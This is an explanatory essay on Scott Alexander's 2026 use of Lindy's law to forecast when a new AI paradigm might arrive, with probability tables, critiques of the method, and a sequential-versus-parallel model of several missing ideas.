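In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander disputes many people's view that if AGI needs a new paradigm, it must be a long way off. He judges the size of the change needed by comparing it with past advances. If language models are the mistake, as LeCun thinks, AGI needs an advance about as important as the transformer, which appeared nine years before the post. If the problem is more fundamental, it may need one as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

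He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. One can write it as:

P(T > t) = a/(a + t)

- T is the number of years until the next advance of that size.
- a is the number of years since the last one.
- P(T > t) is the probability that the wait is longer than t years.

The formula assumes that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances, so the share of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait is longer than t if the whole gap is longer than a + t, so that less than a/(a + t) of it has passed. The probability of this is a/(a + t).

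For the transformer, a is 9. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance that the next advance comes within three years is 25%. The chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, or 50%. Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures for the first two rows of the table, and the figures in the other rows come from the formula.

| Last advance of the necessary size | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | 90% chance within |
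|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years | 531 years |

Alexander considers the rule an upper bound because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI systems will increasingly help them. He also expects a new method to spread faster than the transformer did. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. If scaling stopped working, he thinks companies would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, then continue where they left off.

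### Problems with the estimate

The rule did well in its most famous test. In 1969, the physicist J. Richard Gott applied it to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and estimated a 50% chance that the wall would last between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. But one success is weak evidence for a rule that gives such wide ranges. The formula also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance will take more than 27 years, so it doesn't justify confidence either that AGI is near or that it is far away.

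The answer also depends on which advances one counts. In 1976, nine years after Alexander's date for the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given a median wait of nine years. The next advance on his list came 34 years later, in 2010, and the rule gave only a 21% chance of a wait at least that long. But his list leaves out the spread of backpropagation in 1986, which would have made the wait ten years, one more than the median. Important advances are also hard to recognise when they happen. The transformer began as a better way to translate, and its successor may already be in a paper that few people have noticed.

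Alexander's argument about the number of researchers is plausible but incomplete. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues reported that keeping transistor counts on chips doubling at the usual rate took over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This supports his view that growing fields can keep up their pace as ideas get harder to find, but it also means that progress may slow if the number of researchers stops growing. AI could make up for the lack of new researchers. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a stronger version of the critics' position, in which current systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the designs that would.

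A new method might not use existing data centres efficiently, for the reasons Hooker gives. It might also need data that nobody has collected, such as recordings of robots at work. Twenty-six years passed between the spread of backpropagation and neural networks' success on ImageNet, partly because researchers lacked enough data and computing power. However, when progress from pretraining slowed in 2024, OpenAI already had reasoning models to turn to, much as Alexander would expect. But those models extended the current paradigm, and a replacement could take longer to develop.

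### One missing idea or several

The rule estimates the wait for one advance, but AGI may need more than one. If six ideas are missing (the lower end of Hassabis's 2018 estimate), each would take a team four years on average, and each depends on the one before, the total is 6 × 4 = 24 years.

Now suppose that six teams can work at the same time, and that each has the same chance of success every year however long it has been trying. Mathematicians call this an exponential waiting time. With six teams searching, the first success comes after an average of 4/6 of a year. Five teams are then left, so the next takes another 4/5 of a year, and so on:

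4/6 + 4/5 + 4/4 + 4/3 + 4/2 + 4/1 = 9.8 years

The last idea takes four of those years. The chance of having all six ideas within ten years is about 60% in parallel but only 4% in sequence. If the ideas form two separate chains of three, the average is about 16 years. If only two ideas are missing, which is the upper end of Hassabis's 2026 guess, the average is eight years in sequence and six in parallel.

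Working in parallel saves time only if there are enough people. If a single team splits its effort among all six ideas and progress on each slows in proportion, the average is still 24 years, even if the team moves everyone to the remaining problems after each success. The average falls to ten years only with six full teams from the start. Crowding out could therefore cause a long delay if it left some of the missing ideas without a team, even while the total number of researchers was growing.
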